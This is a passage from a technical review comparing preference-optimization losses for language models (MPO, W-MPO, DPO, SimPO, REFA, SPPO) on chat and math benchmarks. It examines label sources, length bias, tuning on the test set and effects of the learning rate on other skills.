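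The Arena-Hard result is harder to dismiss because MPO leads DPO by 11 points even with the stronger labels, and 95% intervals on this benchmark are only about ±2 points. Longer answers may account for some of the lead. MPO's raw win rate is higher than its length-controlled one, while for DPO with ArmoRM it is slightly lower, which suggests that MPO's answers are longer. Arena-Hard does not adjust for length, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it favors long answers. In their Mistral experiments, a method called CPO trailed SimPO by 8 points in length-controlled win rate but beat it on Arena-Hard, with answers about 50% longer on average.

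The gains are smaller when the compared methods use more similar data. In the AMPO experiment by Gupta and colleagues, one-versus-k losses beat pairwise SimPO by 3 to 5 points in length-controlled win rate and by 1 to 5 points on Arena-Hard.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct, MPO's lead over DPO was small from the start:

| Loss | Scored by | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
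| DPO | PairRM | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | PairRM | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |
| MPO | Skywork | 28.2 | 29.4 | 22.7 |
| W-MPO | Skywork | 29.5 | 30.6 | not reported |

The standard errors here are 1.3 to 1.5 points per model, so MPO's lead of 1.4 points in length-controlled win rate is weak evidence of a real difference. SimPO beats both versions of MPO in win rate, even with the weaker labels. The repeat with ArmoRM did not include Mistral, so it is unclear how much DPO would gain from better labels on this model. If the gain were half as large as on Llama, DPO would be ahead of MPO.

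The two teams also generated text differently. Meng and colleagues sampled the training responses at a temperature of 0.8, and Gupta and colleagues at 1.0. For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues used one fixed temperature per setting, while Gupta and colleagues averaged over several, including greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. In Gupta and colleagues' test on the Mistral SFT model, MPO's win rate was highest with greedy decoding and fell as the temperature rose. Differences between the copied and new scores may therefore reflect how the text was generated as well as the loss.

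The MPO paper's table of standard errors also has a mistake in its DPO row for Llama, which lists the scores of R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty. The row gives 41.1% and 37.8% instead of 40.3% and 37.9%, which slightly understates MPO's lead.

*REFA* analyzes statistical significance at greater length and shows that its on-policy gains over DPO are far larger than the standard errors. However, the DPO and SimPO baselines use PairRM labels while REFA uses Skywork labels, so the analysis doesn't show that the loss caused the gains. SimPO with ArmoRM labels beats REFA's set loss by 4 points in length-controlled win rate.

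### Three rounds against SPPO

Gupta and colleagues also trained in three rounds, with the prompts split between the rounds. The current model wrote five new responses to each prompt before training continued. Their baseline is Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), a 2024 method that also trains a model on its own responses over several rounds. *REFA* reports the same experiment with its own loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

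| Round | Mistral, SPPO (%) | Mistral, MPO (%) | Mistral, REFA (%) | Llama, SPPO (%) | Llama, MPO (%) | Llama, REFA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.6 | 31.7 | 44.6 | 37.4 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 31.6 | 35.2 | 49.0 | 47.9 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 38.8 | 53.8 | 52.2 |

MPO finishes 15 points ahead of SPPO on Llama and 5 ahead on Mistral. But the SPPO scores come from the paper that introduced it, so the same doubt about labels applies. On Llama, MPO already leads by 13 points after the first of three rounds, so the cause of the lead was present from the start. It could be either the loss or the labels.

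Details of the methods and their training also made a large difference in the first round on Llama. MPO scored 7 points higher than REFA, although both compare sets of responses and both used Skywork to rate them. The two differ in their use of a reference model, end-of-sequence penalty and learning rate. By the third round, the difference in scores was under 2 points.

Three rounds of MPO beat a single pass over all the prompts by 5.2 points on Mistral and 4.8 on Llama. Fresh responses probably explain most of this gain, though the learning rates also differed somewhat. The gain is larger than the one from adding weights to MPO.

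### The gain from weighting

W-MPO beat MPO in all four settings, by 1.9 and 1.7 points off-policy and by 1.3 and 3.1 points on-policy. Each difference is less than twice its standard error, but four gains averaging 2 points make a small real effect fairly likely. Both methods trained on the same scored responses, so labels and copied baselines don't complicate this comparison.

The main doubt is whether W-MPO's weighting constant, α, was tuned on the test benchmark. Gupta and colleagues varied α on the Mistral SFT model and measured the results on AlpacaEval 2 itself. The best result, 20.3%, is also W-MPO's score in the main off-policy table. Choosing α by test score tends to exaggerate W-MPO's gain but not MPO's, because MPO has no α.

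The worst setting, α = 0.01, scored 14.4%, below both plain MPO and DPO. Gupta and colleagues' code divides the scores by α, so this setting would have enlarged the score differences, giving response A 7.4 times as much weight as B, although they say it compressed the differences too much. The result also fits enlargement better, because weights that were too weak would have turned W-MPO into plain MPO, which scored 18.4%. Gentle weighting therefore seems to add about 2 points, while strong weighting can lower the score by 4.

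### One preferred response or several

The one-versus-k loss and the set loss differ mainly in how many responses they treat as preferred. Both papers compare the two losses using the same source of scores each time.

| Experiment | Length-controlled, one-versus-k (%) | Length-controlled, set (%) | Arena-Hard, one-versus-k (%) | Arena-Hard, set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, off-policy, Mistral | 15.2 | 18.4 | 10.1 | 13.2 |
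| MPO, off-policy, Llama | 17.3 | 18.4 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| REFA, off-policy, Mistral | 20.4 | 22.8 | 14.6 | 15.7 |
| REFA, off-policy, Llama | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.5 | 25.4 |
| REFA, on-policy, Mistral | 33.1 | 32.5 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| REFA, on-policy, Llama | 49.6 | 49.7 | 43.2 | 44.7 |

Training Mistral on UltraFeedback data with several preferred responses improves its score by 3.2 points with MPO and 2.4 points with REFA. On Llama, the gain with off-policy data is 1.1 points in one paper and 0.1 points in the other. With on-policy data, the two losses perform equally well.

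One possible reason is that UltraFeedback's responses come from different models, so its two best answers to a prompt may differ in useful ways, whereas the two best of five samples from one model may be nearly the same. The ties also fit Pan and colleagues' finding that replacing the best response with the second-best lowers the win rate. Adding the second-best response could weaken the training signal about as much as it helps.

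If group losses have an on-policy advantage over pairs, these results suggest it comes mostly from the extra rejected responses. That weakens the main argument for MPO over the one-versus-k loss, which is that a good second answer should not count as a negative.

The reference-free version of InfoNCA scored below the set loss in all four of REFA's settings, by 2.3 to 2.8 points in three of them and by 6.9 on-policy with Llama. On-policy, it also scored about 2 points below SimPO with PairRM labels, despite using a stronger reward model. InfoNCA also did worse than MPO in the MPO paper. One team ran all of these tests, but the results consistently indicate that sorting responses into sets works better than matching the model to their scores.

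### Tuning can matter more than the loss

Meng and colleagues tuned DPO and eight alternatives in the same four settings, which makes their results a useful check on claims to beat DPO. Six of the eight, including IPO, KTO and RRHF, had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO in every setting. R-DPO beat DPO narrowly in three settings, and only SimPO, their own method, beat it in all four. SimPO may have had an advantage, since the search ranges allowed 48 hyperparameter combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. Still, a well-tuned DPO is clearly hard to beat, and a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that a new loss is better.

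The learning rate alone can change the result more than any of these losses does. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates and also tested the models on GSM8K (school math) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Learning rate | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
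| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The highest learning rate raised the win rate by 15 points over the lowest but lowered the math score by 20. SimPO's 53.7% win rate, which beats W-MPO's, therefore comes from a model that has lost much of its other ability.

This table contains the best hint of a real on-policy benefit from groups. With the same starting model and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, REFA's set loss scored 49.7% and SimPO scored 38.8%. The two losses are very similar apart from the number of responses and the end-of-sequence penalty. A group loss might therefore reach a high win rate with smaller updates and do less damage to other skills. However, different reward models scored the training data for the two runs, and *REFA* reports no math or knowledge scores that could show whether other skills suffered less.

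### Tests by other teams

Two papers covered earlier include MPO as a baseline for their own methods, so there was no reason to favor it over DPO. In both papers, MPO and DPO were trained on responses from the same pools.

In the GraphDPO experiments, MPO scored between 0.6 points below and 2.9 points above DPO on best-against-worst pairs. In the GroupDPO experiments, MPO beat the same baseline by 0.4 to 1.2 points, although DPO on random pairs beat MPO on the smallest model.

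These leads are much smaller than the 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. The benchmarks measure different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but accuracy is harder to inflate with length or style than a judge's preference. The tests also make it less likely that MPO's advantage comes purely from copied baselines.

The weighted version, W-MPO, beat plain MPO by 1.3 and 0.5 points on GraphDPO's two math benchmarks. The labels in these benchmarks are only right or wrong, so all correct answers to a problem get the same weight, as do all wrong ones. Weighting can change only how strongly each problem affects training, so these small gains are not evidence for emphasizing the best and worst responses within each set, which was W-MPO's original purpose.

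### What chat benchmarks leave out

Gupta and colleagues evaluated MPO only on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. These benchmarks can show that a loss makes a small model write answers that GPT-4 prefers, but they provide little evidence about math, safety or honesty.

Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt. DPO with PairRM labels lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 68.7% to 49.8%, while MMLU hardly changed. With ArmoRM labels, accuracy fell less, to 54.5%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the score rose from 51.7% to 59.0%. DPO's higher win rate came with worse math and better truthfulness, and MPO's win rates do not show which of these changes it would share.

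In one sample from the MPO paper, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. The DPO answer begins "Based on my research", and the MPO answer describes the company as having a UK headquarters and a proven track record. Neither model can look up the site in the benchmark. A judge may well reward the MPO answer for being longer and more specific, even though the detail is probably invented.

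The MPO paper's results are also limited to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Meng and colleagues observed that differences between losses shrink when the starting model is strong and the labels are good. With ArmoRM labels on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, and four losses scored within 1.5 points of each other on Arena-Hard. MPO's lead in the GroupDPO experiments was also smallest on the largest model.

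Human votes give some idea of whether users notice a difference in win rate. Meng and colleagues entered a Gemma-2-9B model in Chatbot Arena after SimPO training had raised its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%. It ranked 25th, while the original model had ranked 36th. Users evidently noticed the 21-point gain, but they might not notice the 2 to 4 points that separate MPO or W-MPO from DPO in the better-matched comparisons.
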